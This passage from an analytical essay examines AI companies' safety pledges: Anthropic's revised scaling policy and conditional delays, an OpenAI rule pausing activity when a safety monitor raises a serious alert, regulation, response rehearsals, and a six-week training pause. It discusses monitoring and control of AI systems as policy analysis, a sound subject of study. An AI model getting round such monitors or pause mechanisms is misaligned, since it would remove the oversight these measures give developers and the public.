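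People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. The latter view goes too far, given what happened with the first promise. The board changed the policy, which it could legally do at any time.

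Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it has contained it at least as well. In a close race against a careless competitor, it may pause but has not promised to.

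The threshold for these promises is also hard to apply. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8 times, includes the doubling threshold, if METR's measure is close enough to the policy's.

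| Promise | Finding | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Kehoe on leaded petrol, 1925 | proof of actual danger to the public | stop selling it | sales continued for decades |
| Anthropic, 2023 | a model may have a specified dangerous ability | stricter safeguards | applied in May 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | safeguards fall behind the models | pause training | withdrawn in February 2026 |
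| OpenAI, 2026 | a monitor raises a most serious alert | pause the activity unless staff find within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | adopted after the July attack |

Anthropic was far more specific than Kehoe, but it still judged its own models and could rewrite the rules. OpenAI's rule is the best designed of the four for a fast response, because the activity stops unless somebody shows that it is safe to continue. It is also the easiest to follow, since a company loses much less by halting one run than by halting its research. But the rule covers incidents that a monitor can detect, and would not help much with slowly accumulating evidence that alignment is hard.

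### Legal powers and rehearsals

A law could bind all the developers in a country at once, which would partly answer Anthropic's argument about competition. It would also let someone outside the company judge the evidence. If the law gave a regulator standing authority over models still in training or testing, the regulator could respond to new evidence without waiting for another law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

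Practising the response is cheaper and does not require legislation. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so the tests might have made the models look less capable than they were. Anthropic judged that these mistakes had posed little risk, but they could have mattered with a more dangerous model. A company could go further by giving its managers simulated evidence of a serious alignment failure and timing how long they took to stop training. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a real alarm on 27 June, a mistake that a rehearsal might have exposed.

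None of these measures can speed up research. If alignment is hard, a fix may not exist when the evidence arrives, and L will then include the time needed to invent one. A pause could give researchers more time by delaying T, provided competitors also paused.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and its shares rose about 7 per cent that morning (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). So investors do not always punish a company for slowing down, at least when the delay is only six weeks.

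Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop the next one. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, 14 days is about a tenth of the doubling time, and 60 to 90 days is roughly half to two-thirds of it. Two weeks may be enough to repeat standard tests, but not to complete a study like the laboratory trial that models had overtaken. Anthropic says it may extend the six-week delay if its safeguards are not good enough by January, and it will judge that itself.
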